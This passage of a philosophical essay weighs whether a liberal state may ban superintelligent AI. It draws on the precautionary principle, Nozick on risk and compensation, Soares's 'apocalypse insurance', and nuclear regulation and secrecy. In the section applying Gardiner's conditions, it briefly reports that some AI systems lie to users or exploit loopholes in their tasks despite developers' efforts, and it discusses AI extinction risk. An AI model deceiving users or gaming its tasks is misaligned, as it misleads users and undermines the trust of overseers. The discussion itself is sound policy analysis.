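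The strongest reply to Huemer's conclusion is that restrictions carry risks too. A reader pointed out that if tyranny halved the quality of life, that would be as bad as losing 50 trillion of the 100 trillion future lives. Even a permanent tyranny that made every future life worse by one part in a million would cancel the benefit of removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. Anyone who argues for surveillance by appealing to the enormous number of future lives has to count its harms across the same number of lives.

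Governments might also end the world themselves. Huemer accepts this, but thinks individuals with the same weapons would be far more dangerous, because almost everyone wants to survive and a large group is therefore unlikely to choose extinction. Yet in the same essay he complains that the American president may launch a nuclear first strike at any time and for any reason. A government in which one person can make that decision isn't a large group in the relevant sense, and a tyranny is more likely to give one person that power. The danger from governments means that a legislator must estimate how much a ban would reduce the risk and subtract any dangers the ban would create, not that the state should do nothing.

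### The precautionary principle

These calculations all need a probability, and sometimes nobody has one reliable enough to use. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for such cases. The rules permit or require action against a serious threat before anyone has proved it is real. Supporters of the principle often cite asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger for years because scientists hadn't established the link with lung disease, and by the time they had, it was too late to prevent much of the damage.

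Versions of the precautionary principle differ greatly in strength. Under the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, goes further. It calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

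Under the strong form of the principle, which reads that burden strictly, an inventor must prove that a technology is safe before the state allows it. Muldoon (2019), in *Don't ban new technologies; experiment with them carefully*, objects that this reverses the presumption of liberty, because people may then do only what a rule allows. The strong form also protects old technologies that may be more dangerous than the new ones. By early 2019, shared electric scooters had injured at least 1,500 Americans over 38.5 million rides, but some riders would otherwise have travelled by car, which is far more dangerous. Muldoon would let people try most inventions, leave the first injuries to the courts, and write regulations once a pattern of harm appears.

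This advice is sensible for scooters, but it relies on society surviving the first cases and learning from them. Muldoon himself accepts precaution for harms that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as lead in children's drinking water. In 2019 he listed AI systems among the technologies that legislators were too quick to ban, and he thought new technologies in general were not doing irreversible damage. A superintelligence that killed everyone would be the clearest exception, since no one would be left to learn from it.

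According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes the strong form of the precautionary principle to require regulation of every possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even when the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. He objects that regulation creates risks as well. If the state bans a new drug, patients the drug would have cured may die, so under the strong form the state may neither allow the drug nor ban it. Sunstein thinks weaker versions avoid this problem only by becoming trivial, because nobody claims that the state must wait for absolute proof before it regulates.

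Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. They also deny that the weak versions are trivial. Daniel Steel, for example, argues that if uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, a legislature can't insist on a cost-benefit analysis that needs probabilities nobody has. Sunstein's objection still applies to anyone who wants to ban AI merely because its makers can't prove it safe, since supporters of a ban can't prove that the ban is safe either.

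### Preparing for the worst case

Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, tried to keep only what is reasonable in precaution. He started from maximin, the rule that one should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, this is far too cautious. Given a choice between an option worth either 7 or 6 and another worth either 15 or 5, one would have to take the first, giving up a chance of 15 because the first option's worst outcome is one point better.

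Rawls had suggested that maximin makes sense only in special circumstances, and Gardiner used these to mark out a core precautionary principle. In his fuller statement of 2006 he gives four conditions:

1. The decision-makers can't know how likely the outcomes are, or their knowledge is extremely insecure.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
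3. The options that maximin rules out have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner argued in 2004 that climate change plausibly meets these conditions. Some possible outcomes were catastrophic, and nobody knew the probability of abrupt changes. The estimated cost of stabilizing emissions was about 2% of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling had calculated that a loss of this size would delay the doubling of Americans' income from 2060 to 2062.

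*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule can capture what careful people do, and that the varied practices of navigation are a better guide. Even Gardiner's rule can give odd results when a precaution might fail. Hansson imagined a lake that seems to be dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would somewhat harm the animals that drink there. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the outcomes are as follows.

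| | Only the iron can save the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst outcome of adding iron to the lake is −17 and the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, so a follower of maximin does nothing. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each outcome with the best one possible in the same circumstances. Doing nothing can fall short by as much as 7 and adding iron by at most 5, so a follower of this rule adds iron. Hansson considers doing nothing the truly precautionary choice. Others prefer the regret rule because it takes account of lost benefits.

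### Expert estimates of AI catastrophe

Whether AI meets Gardiner's conditions depends partly on what experts believe and how well they could know it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and are arguing for a worldwide halt, so they have a reason to select alarming figures, though they cite a source for each.

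Their main survey evidence is from 2023, when 38% of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The other 62% gave a lower chance. The question assumed that somebody would build AI able to outperform humans at every task, so the answers don't measure the chance of that happening. Researchers' views may also have changed after three years of rapid progress. AI researchers know a great deal about how AI works, but that doesn't make them good at forecasting the fate of humanity, and they have no record of similar forecasts to check.

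The other numbers are the opinions of individuals. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, said in 2023 that he saw a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. Neither man was speaking only of extinction, so multiplying these percentages by 8 billion would overstate the expected deaths. Amodei's position might lead him to play down the danger of his products or to exaggerate their power, and it is hard to know which. There are no past cases from which to derive any of these figures.

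### Applying the conditions to AI

The estimates are most useful for deciding whether the danger is realistic. Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the precautionary principle for climate policy, writes that scholars seem to agree that precaution requires a realistic possibility, not a far-fetched fantasy. Scher and colleagues offer some reasons to take the possibility seriously. An AI system's behaviour comes from automated training rather than code that engineers write line by line. The training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can reliably read a system's goals from them. Some systems lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks even though their developers have tried to prevent it. This is still a long way from a system that kills everybody, and they don't claim to defend every step between the two. But more than a third of the researchers in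 a survey see at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster, which makes it difficult to call the danger a fantasy, although they might all be making the same mistake.

The condition about unknown probabilities also seems to hold, because the estimates rest on little evidence. If supporters of a ban trust the 10% figure, they can calculate an expected value and don't need Gardiner's principle. If they don't trust it, they may appeal to the principle but can't cite 800 million expected deaths as a finding. They may still be able to rely partly on both the estimate and the principle. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for giving the worst case extra weight. People can't assign sharp probabilities, and they may reasonably care more about worse outcomes. The second reason applies even when the probabilities are known. Opponents who are confident that the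 risk is negligible have to explain how they know, since they have no past cases to go on either.

Extinction is an unacceptable outcome, but the cautious option must also guarantee something better, and a ban might not. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. In that case a ban resembles the iron in Hansson's lake. Humanity might give up the benefits of AI and die anyway, which is slightly worse than dying without having given them up, so a strict follower of maximin would oppose the ban. Minimax regret supports it, because needlessly delaying AI is a much smaller mistake than allowing an extinction that a ban would have prevented. A ban that every country enforced would come closer to guaranteeing survival, but its worst case could be an oppressive world government. According to the proposal,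 a halt creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but a smaller one than the present course does.

AI fits least well with the requirement that people care little about the gains they would forgo. Schelling's Americans had to wait two years for the same income, whereas the halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last decades. It would leave today's AI in use, but they accept that it would sacrifice beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. A patient with a fatal disease that a superintelligence might have cured would care a great deal about that loss, because she would die during the delay even if her grandchildren eventually got the cure. Citizens who disagree about how much these gains matter may also disagree about whether the ban is legitimate.

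The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jonathan Aldred reads the requirement in a way that makes it easier to meet. On his reading, people care little about the gains if some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them, and extinction is a good candidate. But if no gain could justify any chance of extinction, the state would have to forbid everything that carries the slightest such chance, the same absurd demand that Huemer found in theories of absolute rights. More plausibly, even very large gains can't justify a substantial chance of extinction, and then the size of the chance matters again.

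Scher and colleagues argue that accepting a 10% chance of catastrophe would be inconsistent with how people treat other dangers. The nuclear industry, for instance, takes strict measures against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison strongly supports strict measures, but not necessarily a ban, since states license nuclear power stations. The proposal goes further on the grounds that neither builders nor regulators know how to make a superintelligence safe, so regulators would not know what conditions to write into a licence.

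## Choosing between a ban, compensation and compulsory insurance

A state that can't tell builders how to make a machine safe might still let them build it and make them pay for the danger. It could require them to compensate the victims of an accident, buy insurance beforehand, or pay everyone they put at risk. Each of these leaves people freer than a ban does, so a liberal should want to know why they aren't enough. Nozick is a good test case because he believed in strong individual rights and a very small state. If even he would sometimes forbid conduct that only might harm others, liberals who believe in weaker rights can hardly reject every such ban on principle.

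### Why payment afterwards isn't always enough

Nozick imagined a boundary around each person and asked why the law should forbid others to cross it without her consent, provided they pay her full compensation. Full compensation leaves her no worse off than if they had not crossed it.

One reason is that full compensation gives all the gains to the person who crosses another's boundary. Suppose a woman would sell her shed for $5,000 and her neighbour would pay up to $9,000 for it. If they bargain, they will settle on a price in between and both will gain. If he may simply take the shed and leave her $5,000, he keeps the whole $4,000 gain.

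Fear is a more important reason to ban an act rather than allow it with compensation. A man who hears that somebody slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the victim lucky. He will feel differently if a stranger says he may break the man's arm next month and will pay him $2,000 if he does. The stranger pays the people he attacks, but not the others who spent the month afraid. Nozick concluded that the public has an interest in forbidding acts that people fear even when they expect full compensation. He didn't think this covered every act. Few people, for example, would be afraid that someone might borrow their car and pay for the inconvenience. He also admitted that he couldn't explain why people fear something that would leave them no worse off overall.

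Victims who die can't receive compensation. As a partial remedy, Nozick suggested that a person could sell a company the right to any payment due after her death, and spend the money while she lived. This might work for ordinary accidents, but no company would buy the right to a payment for human extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or collect it.

### Why the law can't forbid every risk

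Nozick also didn't want to forbid every act that crosses the boundary set by someone's rights without their consent. Under such a ban, people would live in fear of being punished for accidents. They also often can't ask permission because they don't know whom they will affect. An airline, for example, can't know in advance whose roof a plane might hit.

Nozick considered forbidding an act once the expected harm to somebody reaches a fixed amount. But his own tradition holds that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, which suggests a limit of one penny. If a life is worth $13 million, a one-in-1.3-billion chance of death is an expected harm of one penny, and many car journeys would be illegal. Nozick could not find a principled way to set the limit higher.

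People accept the danger that trains and mines pose to passers-by because these are useful, but they don't accept a game of Russian roulette played on strangers, even if it is no more dangerous. Somebody has to decide which activities are useful enough to allow, and Nozick saw no one who would have the right to do so without a state.

The legal philosopher Charles Fried proposed that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death in exchange for the freedom to pursue their own ends. Nozick thought this somewhat unfair to children, who may die before they have imposed any risks of their own. The exchange works even less well for superintelligent AI. Motorists are also pedestrians, so they face the same kind of risk they impose, but most people will never impose a comparable risk of death on an AI company's shareholders.

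### Whom a ban must compensate

An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If the state takes away his licence, other people are safer and he has to pay for taxis. Nozick held that those who gain the safety must compensate him for this disadvantage. He argued that they may have a right to stop him only if they compensate him, against the objection that they either have a right to stop him and owe him nothing, or have no right and should leave him alone. This condition also discourages pointless bans, because people won't pay for a ban that is worth less to them than it costs the person it restricts.

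Nozick didn't think that everyone restricted by a ban deserves compensation. In *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, Handfield sorts Nozick's scattered remarks on this into three cases by imagining that the people in danger pay the other party to promise not to carry out the dangerous activity.

1. They are better off because the other party is there to trade with, as customers are better off for having a shop nearby. Forbidding the activity is then like taking goods off the shelf and paying later. They owe market compensation, the price that bargaining would have produced, which is usually more than full compensation. Since nobody can know this price without bargaining, there is a strong presumption against a ban.
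2. They would be no worse off if the other party didn't exist, but she has her own reasons for the activity. They owe her only enough to remove any disadvantage.
3. They would be no worse off without her, and she proposes the activity only so that they will pay her to give it up. They owe her nothing. A woman who threatens to play Russian roulette on somebody unless he pays her is an example.

Nozick admitted that he had no theory of disadvantage. He compared a person's position with what is normal for other people, so a manufacturer who has to give up a dangerous process isn't disadvantaged if he has other ways to make a profit. If the process were his only way to make a living, Nozick thought he should perhaps receive some compensation. Handfield infers that disadvantage doesn't depend on a person's tastes. In Nozick's theory, a vigilante who has to leave justice to others receives affordable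 protection in return, but no compensation for losing the excitement of pursuing offenders.

### What the state would owe an AI company

Suppose a laboratory expects to earn $1 million from a dangerous experiment, and its neighbours would pay up to $5 million to prevent it. Full compensation would be $1 million, while bargaining might produce a price anywhere between $1 million and $5 million. But if the laboratory can turn to other profitable work, as most can, it suffers no disadvantage and the neighbours owe it nothing.

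A company that wants to build superintelligent AI seems to be in the same position. It has its own reasons for building the machine, and it can still sell other software. Its investors lose a chance of enormous profits, but most people never had that chance. The company might object that it resembles the shop because the public benefits from its existing products. But when the company agrees not to build a superintelligence, the public gets only the safety it would have had if nobody had planned to build one. Paying the company more than it needs to offset its disadvantage would reward it for having been dangerous.

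Individuals may have better claims to compensation. The state might owe retraining or a pension to a researcher who can do only the work it has banned, or to a technician whose small laboratory worked only with a banned pathogen. It would not owe a scientist more for having enjoyed the work.

Users' claims to compensation depend on what the ban takes away. A law that withdrew AI tools that most people already relied on for their jobs would resemble taking away the epileptic's licence. A law that only prevents a future superintelligence leaves everybody in the normal position, so on Nozick's theory the state would owe nothing, even to the patient who dies waiting for a cure. A legislature should still count her loss when deciding whether to impose the ban.

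### Whether rights can handle risk

Nozick explains what the state owes after it forbids a risk, but not how large the risk must be before the state may forbid it. His critics disagree about whether a theory of rights can set this threshold. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, reports Peter Railton's doubt that natural rights theories like Locke's can give an adequate account of risk at all.

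McKerlie (1986), in *Rights and Risk*, thinks that Nozick's argument about risk can be answered, but that rights fail for a deeper reason. Whether an action violates rights depends on the claims of separate individuals, and a danger may be serious only when everybody is considered together. McCarthy adapts an example from McKerlie. A man can dump a noxious chemical in a pond, giving one neighbour a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, or in a river, giving a million people a one-in-a-million chance each. Using the river would kill one person on average, 100,000 times as many as using the pond, yet each person downstream has a weaker complaint than the neighbour by the pond.

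This difficulty matters less when a machine might kill everyone at once. A 10% chance of extinction is a 10% chance of death for each person alive, and anyone could complain about that on her own behalf. If the chance is one in a million, the expected number of deaths is still 8,000, but each person's complaint is tiny and McKerlie's objection applies in full.

McCarthy offers a sliding scale, like Feinberg's, in place of the line that Nozick didn't draw. The greater the risk, the greater the benefit needed to justify it. He holds that people have a right not to be put at any risk of harm, however small, but that rights aren't absolute. If a man suddenly needs some of his absent neighbour's medicine to stay alive, he may take it, though he must compensate her later. Similarly, the pleasure of a Sunday drive justifies a one-in-a-million risk to somebody who lives by the road. But some conduct,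 such as exposing a person to high levels of radiation, is so dangerous that ordinarily no benefit would justify it. If a risk violates people's rights and nothing justifies it, others may use proportionate force to stop it, and the state may punish it.

A believer in rights can use the scale to defend a ban on superintelligent AI, but he must then weigh benefits against dangers, which he may have hoped to avoid by appealing to rights. McCarthy leaves much of this weighing to intuition, so his theory will not settle a disagreement between an engineer who thinks the risk of AI is negligible and a neighbour who thinks it is one in ten.

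### The libertarian case against Nozick

Some libertarians think Nozick conceded too much by allowing anyone to forbid a mere risk. The economist Murray Rothbard complained in 1977 that once people may use force against activities they fear, "the sky is the limit". Warren (2026) largely agrees in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*. In Nozick's account, the state grows out of a private protection agency that forbids outsiders to punish its clients by unreliable methods. Warren points out that the agency may also forbid methods that nobody knows to be unreliable, which gives it very wide powers.

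Warren would rather permit force only against aggressive acts. An armed robber breaking into a house has begun one, but a group of known robbers meeting for pizza has not, even if the meeting makes a robbery more likely. By this standard, training a dangerous AI seems closer to the meeting than to the break-in, at least until the system attacks somebody. But Warren concedes in a footnote that his approach wouldn't obviously cover drunk driving or "dangerous science experiments". Building a superintelligence, the most important case here, could well be such an experiment, so he has no ready answer to it.

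Many believers in natural rights also make an exception for imminent catastrophe. Warren thinks it is all right to kill a mad scientist to save the world, and gives the hypothetical example of a Professor Evil whose machine will destroy reality at the press of a button. But the head of an AI company presumably doesn't want to destroy anything, and by the time everyone agrees that a catastrophe is imminent, it may be too late to prevent it.

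Warren also objects to Nozick's account of compensation. He argues that a just price is hard to define unless people agree to it freely, and that Nozick counts an offer as sufficient even when the person refuses it. This matters if a state owes money to an unemployable researcher, because nobody could say for certain how much. It does little to help the AI company, which Nozick would probably say is owed nothing anyway.

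Warren mainly targets Nozick's attempt to show that a state could arise without violating anybody's rights. Even if that attempt fails, someone who already accepts the state can still ask what it may forbid. Rothbard's complaint that Nozick names no threshold of risk is harder to set aside, because without one Nozick can't show that superintelligent AI is dangerous enough to ban. Nozick's chapter supports the more modest conclusion that a liberal who takes rights very seriously can support a ban before anyone has been harmed.

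### Paying people before the risk

Ordinary liability law makes people pay only if they do harm. McCarthy argues that this can compensate everyone at risk, including those who are never harmed. Apart from any fear, a person who is certain to be fully paid for any injury is no worse off for running the risk. The rule also costs little to administer. For a one-in-10,000 risk, paying only the injured requires about one payment for every 10,000 people exposed, and no court has to work out how likely the injury was. But the rule works only if payment is guaranteed, and nobody can guarantee payment for extinction.

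Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in 2023 that AI developers buy what he called apocalypse insurance. He wanted to show that a libertarian can tell them to stop without making an exception to free-market principles. Libertarians commonly say that a factory owner who covers the neighbourhood in lead dust should pay for the damage, and that a large enough bill will persuade him to use another metal. If the damage could exceed everything he owns, he should be insured. Suppose a hundred people each have $1 million and a 1% chance of causing $10 million of damage. None of them could pay for an accident alone, but if each puts in $100,000, the pool covers the one accident expected on average. Soares thinks that someone who takes such risks uninsured keeps the gains and leaves the losses to others, which he regards as a kind of theft. He calls limited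 liability, which protects a company's owners from its debts, a subsidy for risk.

Normal insurance would be useless against the end of the world, because insurers would never have to pay a claim and so would sell policies for almost nothing. Soares therefore wants developers to be allowed to take the risk only if they first pay everyone they endanger. They could raise the money by borrowing against their expected success, but if they still couldn't pay, they would have to stop.

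### How much the developers would owe

American government agencies value a statistical life at about $13 million. This means roughly that a million people would each pay $13 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, and so would together pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. The United States has about 340 million people, so a developer would owe Americans the following amounts.

| Chance that the AI kills everyone | Payment per person | Total for the United States |
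|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $13 | $4.4 billion |
| One in 10,000 | $1,300 | $442 billion |
| 1% | $130,000 | $44 trillion |
| 10% | $1.3 million | $442 trillion |

A large company could afford to impose the one-in-a-million risk. No company could pay for a 1% risk, which would cost more than the American economy produces in a year. A company with $1 trillion to spend could afford a risk of about one in 4,400, or about one in 100,000 if it had to pay all 8 billion people at the same rate. It might prefer to pay people in poor countries less, because they tend to accept less money for the same danger, but that would make it cheaper to endanger the poor than the rich.

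Even the larger sums are probably too low. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, such as those that workers take for higher wages in dangerous jobs. Someone who accepts $13 for a one-in-a-million risk may well refuse $1.3 million for a 10% risk, and hardly anyone would accept $13 million for certain death. The table also leaves out people not yet born, whereas Soares would base the premium on the loss of humanity's whole future.

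The payments also depend heavily on who estimates the risk. A developer who puts the risk at one in a million would offer each person $13, while a critic who puts it at 10% would demand 100,000 times as much. Soares suggests that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could help set the premium. But nobody could collect on a winning bet on extinction, so such a market would probably understate the danger.

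Soares describes the payment as a trade, but a trade requires both sides to agree, and among 340 million people some would refuse at any price. Letting each of them veto the machine would amount to a ban, while making them accept the official price would let the developer buy the right to endanger them against their will, as in Nozick's example of the man with the $2,000 arm.

### Why Soares still wants a shutdown

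Soares doesn't expect anybody to introduce apocalypse insurance. He would like a world in which civilized people refused to trade with companies that hadn't paid for it, so that no one needed to use force, but he thinks humanity lacks the institutions to calculate and collect the premiums. States already exist and have cooperated to control nuclear weapons, so he supports a worldwide shutdown of AI development, enforced by an alliance of states, until people understand what they are building. He calls governments a last resort and doubts that they will succeed. He turned to them because he judged that years of technical research on making AI safe had made little progress.

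Compulsory insurance would stop a developer who can't pay the premium, just as a shutdown would, but only until the premium falls to an amount the developer can pay. If engineers cut the risk from 1% to one in a million, the premium for covering Americans falls from $44 trillion to $4.4 billion and the company may go ahead. A shutdown continues until a government lifts it. Insurance wouldn't save much enforcement, though, because someone would still have to find developers building in secret without insurance.

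### The cap on nuclear liability

The United States did nearly the opposite of what Soares recommends when it faced a similar choice over nuclear power. In the 1950s, private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and companies would not build without protection from larger claims. So in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million and committed the government to paying most of that amount.

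The operators now provide the money themselves. They buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more, all of them contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The total is roughly $16 billion, enough to compensate for about 1,200 deaths at $13 million each. The operators owe nothing beyond that, although Congress has promised to consider what else the victims need.

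In return for the cap, operators give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims can claim without proving that anyone was careless. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1978, partly because it considered the guaranteed fund a reasonable substitute for the uncertain results of suing. Handfield defends no-fault motor insurance on similar grounds. Drivers may receive less than a court would have awarded, but they are almost certain to receive something, and he thinks even Nozick could accept the exchange. Drivers, however, endanger one another and share the savings. A family living beside a reactor bears a risk without imposing one on anybody else, and the cap leaves the family with part of the cost of that risk.

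An AI company might ask for a similar cap, arguing that no insurer will cover it and that the country needs its product. The request is at least worth considering for accidents that most people would survive, because a government would remain to help victims the fund didn't compensate. If an accident caused extinction, nobody would be alive to sue, so a cap would make no difference to the company.

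## Choosing what to ban: the example of nuclear materials and secrets

American companies may own nuclear reactors and the uranium that fuels them, but an American who possesses a nuclear bomb faces at least 25 years in prison. In 1946 Congress took nearly all nuclear technology out of private hands, and over the next eighteen years it returned much of the civilian part under licence. Congress also made it a crime to share certain ideas about nuclear weapons, and liberals have objected to that far more than to the ban on owning the weapons.

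### The monopoly of 1946

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission and made it the only legal owner of fissile material, which means plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that can release a great deal of energy through a nuclear chain reaction. Nobody else could own a plant able to make enough of this material for a bomb within a reasonable time, and nobody could make or acquire an atomic weapon without authorization. These rules applied to companies, universities, foreign governments and even other U.S. government agencies, since Congress counted all of them as "persons". A uranium reactor normally makes plutonium as it runs, so in practice no private company could own a nuclear power station.

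Congress left more activities legal than the word "monopoly" suggests. A prospector could dig up uranium ore without a licence, though he needed one to sell more than a trivial amount. A university could own equipment that made small quantities of fissile material for research. Laboratories and hospitals could ask the Commission for material, and Congress directed it to distribute enough for widespread independent research, but never enough for any applicant to build a weapon. Even private research on weapons remained legal, though building them privately was banned.

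The government took ownership of fissile material but had to pay the owners just compensation. Owners who thought the sum too low could take half of it and sue for more. Nozick might have found this generous, because he thought a ban does not disadvantage a business that can turn to other profitable work.

### Private reactors and private fuel

Eight years later, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* opened nuclear power to private companies. Making, owning, importing or exporting a reactor without a licence was still a crime. To get a commercial licence, a company had to accept the Commission's safety standards, share technical information, and show that its plans were useful in proportion to the nuclear material they would consume. Licences lasted up to forty years, and no company under foreign control could have one. The government still owned the fuel, so operators in effect rented it.

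Congress told the Commission to regulate reactors used in medicine and research only as much as security and public safety required, which is close to the idea of the least restrictive means. It gave no such instruction for commercial licences.

In 1964 Congress let licensed companies own the fuel too. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) called compulsory state ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and promised that the government would keep the control it needed. The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (U.S. Congress, 1964) also stated that the change did not reduce the Commission's responsibility for security and public health. If the aim is to keep people from building bombs, it matters little who owns the uranium, provided the state knows where it is and can stop anyone from diverting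 it, though a libertarian could say that a company hardly owns uranium it can't sell or move without permission.

While Congress relaxed the rules on reactors and fuel, it tightened the ban on weapons. In 1946 a person who built a bomb without meaning to injure the United States or help a foreign country faced at most five years in prison. Today the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* bans anyone, inside or outside the United States, from knowingly making, acquiring or possessing an atomic weapon, or taking part in developing one. Congress added the clause on development in 2004, and it probably covers much of the private weapons research that was legal in 1946. Penalties now run from 25 years to life, with a minimum of 30 years for anyone who uses a bomb or threatens to. Running a reactor without a licence normally carries at most ten years.

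The ban on owning bombs applies only to people who own one "knowingly", so it doesn't cover somebody who buys a house without knowing that there is a bomb in the cellar. It does cover a woman who put the bomb there herself, even if she never intends to use it. The ban therefore plainly fails Husak's test that the offender should generally have intended the harm.

### Information that is secret from the start

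Congress also restricted what people could tell one another. In 1946 it defined restricted data as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Commission decided was safe to publish. Anyone who passed on such data with reason to believe it would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign country could go to prison for ten years. If the person intended to injure the United States, a jury could recommend death. The first draft of the law would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information, but legislators found it hard to separate the two, and the final version covered nearly everything.

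Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, describes two unusual features of restricted data. Officials have to decide to classify other state secrets, but anything that fits the definition of restricted data is secret as soon as somebody thinks of it, and officials can only decide whether to release it. Specialists call such information "born classified". Restricted data also doesn't have to belong to the government. If a student works out a new way to trigger a bomb, her notes are restricted data. She is allowed to keep thinking about the idea, but she may be committing a crime if she posts it online. The government most recently classified privately generated nuclear information in 2001, according to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), which calls the policy constitutionally questionable.

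### The Progressive case

In 1979 the government used this power against *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for it called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* notes that he had no security clearance and no access to restricted data. On 27 February the magazine's managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. They answered that a significant part was restricted data and offered to help rewrite that part so the rest could be published. The magazine refused, and the government sued. On 9 March a federal court temporarily forbade publication.

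Later that month, Judge Warren had to decide whether to extend the order until a trial (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren 1979). The magazine argued that Morland had merely collected facts that any diligent person could find. The government replied that someone can create a new secret by putting public facts together. The article contained concepts that Warren could not find in any public source. He also thought that it took skill to pick out the relevant facts, and recalled that the physicist G. I. Taylor had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

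Warren thought that a medium-sized country could use the article to avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not expect it to help a lone terrorist, since "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement"; the work takes a large industry and a team of resourceful scientists. To show that the design was hard to discover, he pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American test. But by his own account most countries lacked the industry to build one even if they had known how, so the small number is weaker evidence than it looks.

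His main argument rested on what he called a disparity of risk between the two mistakes he could make. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously harm the freedom of the press, but his decision could later be overturned. If he wrongly allowed it, he might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation", which would be irreversible. He also saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He offered the two sides mediation and, when that did not settle the dispute, issued the injunction. As far as he knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

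This reasoning, like some precautionary arguments for banning AI, includes no estimate of how likely the catastrophe is, so a judge could also use it to suppress an ordinary physics textbook. Warren also applied a stricter test, which required the harm to be grave, direct, immediate and irreparable. But if a foreign country gets a bomb a few years early and may never use it, the harm seems rather indirect and hardly immediate. Warren admitted that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" held opposite opinions about the danger.

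Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, criticized the government's theory a few days before the injunction. He was not neutral, since he was an executive of the New York Times Company, whose newspaper had won the right in 1971 to publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. He argued that every invention combines facts already public, so if a new combination can be a state secret, any invention in the atomic field becomes government property. He also doubted that the law applied to the press, because Congress had forbidden people to "communicate" restricted data and hadn't mentioned publishing it. Warren thought that communicating included publishing in a magazine.

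Goodale also made the practical point that if such an article was as easy to write as it seemed, plenty of people around the world could write one. He was right. In September 1979, while the case was on appeal, the *Madison Press Connection*, a local newspaper, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of the design for himself. The government then gave up. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dismissed the appeal on 1 October, and The Progressive ran Morland's article as its cover story in November. No higher court ever ruled in the case on whether the state may suppress an idea that a citizen has come up with on his own.

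The lawsuit may even have helped to spread the secret. Foreign weapons designers who read Morland's theory in an obscure magazine would have had to guess whether it was right, but American officials effectively confirmed it by suing. No known catastrophe has resulted from the article. That is weak evidence against Warren, who said only that publication could lead to a disaster.

### Why ideas are harder to ban than uranium

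Almost every liberal considers free speech more important than the freedom to trade plutonium. A company that has to hand over its plutonium can still criticize the law publicly, but a writer who may not discuss a secret can't fully explain what is wrong with keeping it. Warren was probably right that most debates about nuclear policy don't require a description of the bomb. But the magazine's editor wanted to show that the secrecy was ineffective, and the best proof was an article by an outsider who had found out the secret.

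The harm from an idea is also more remote. Before Morland's article could lead to any deaths, a government would have to read it, decide to build the bomb, obtain the materials, and use the bomb or let somebody else use it. If the state already controls materials such as plutonium, it can stop most readers from building a bomb without restricting the writer, because knowing exactly how a bomb works isn't enough to build one.

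A ban on material is also easier to obey, because a laboratory can find out whether it has plutonium and how much. A writer has much more trouble telling whether a paragraph contains restricted data, because the definition is so broad and the government can't publish a list of its secrets. When Morland's editors asked about his article, the government took them to court.

The two bans also require different kinds of enforcement. The Commission could keep a hospital from building a bomb by limiting how much material it received, regardless of the doctors' politics. It could not make a secret safe to share with a physicist by giving him only part of it, at least when he needed the secret for his work. So Congress had the Federal Bureau of Investigation look into the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people who would have access to restricted data. A liberal who worries about surveillance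 has good reason to prefer limits on the quantity of material.

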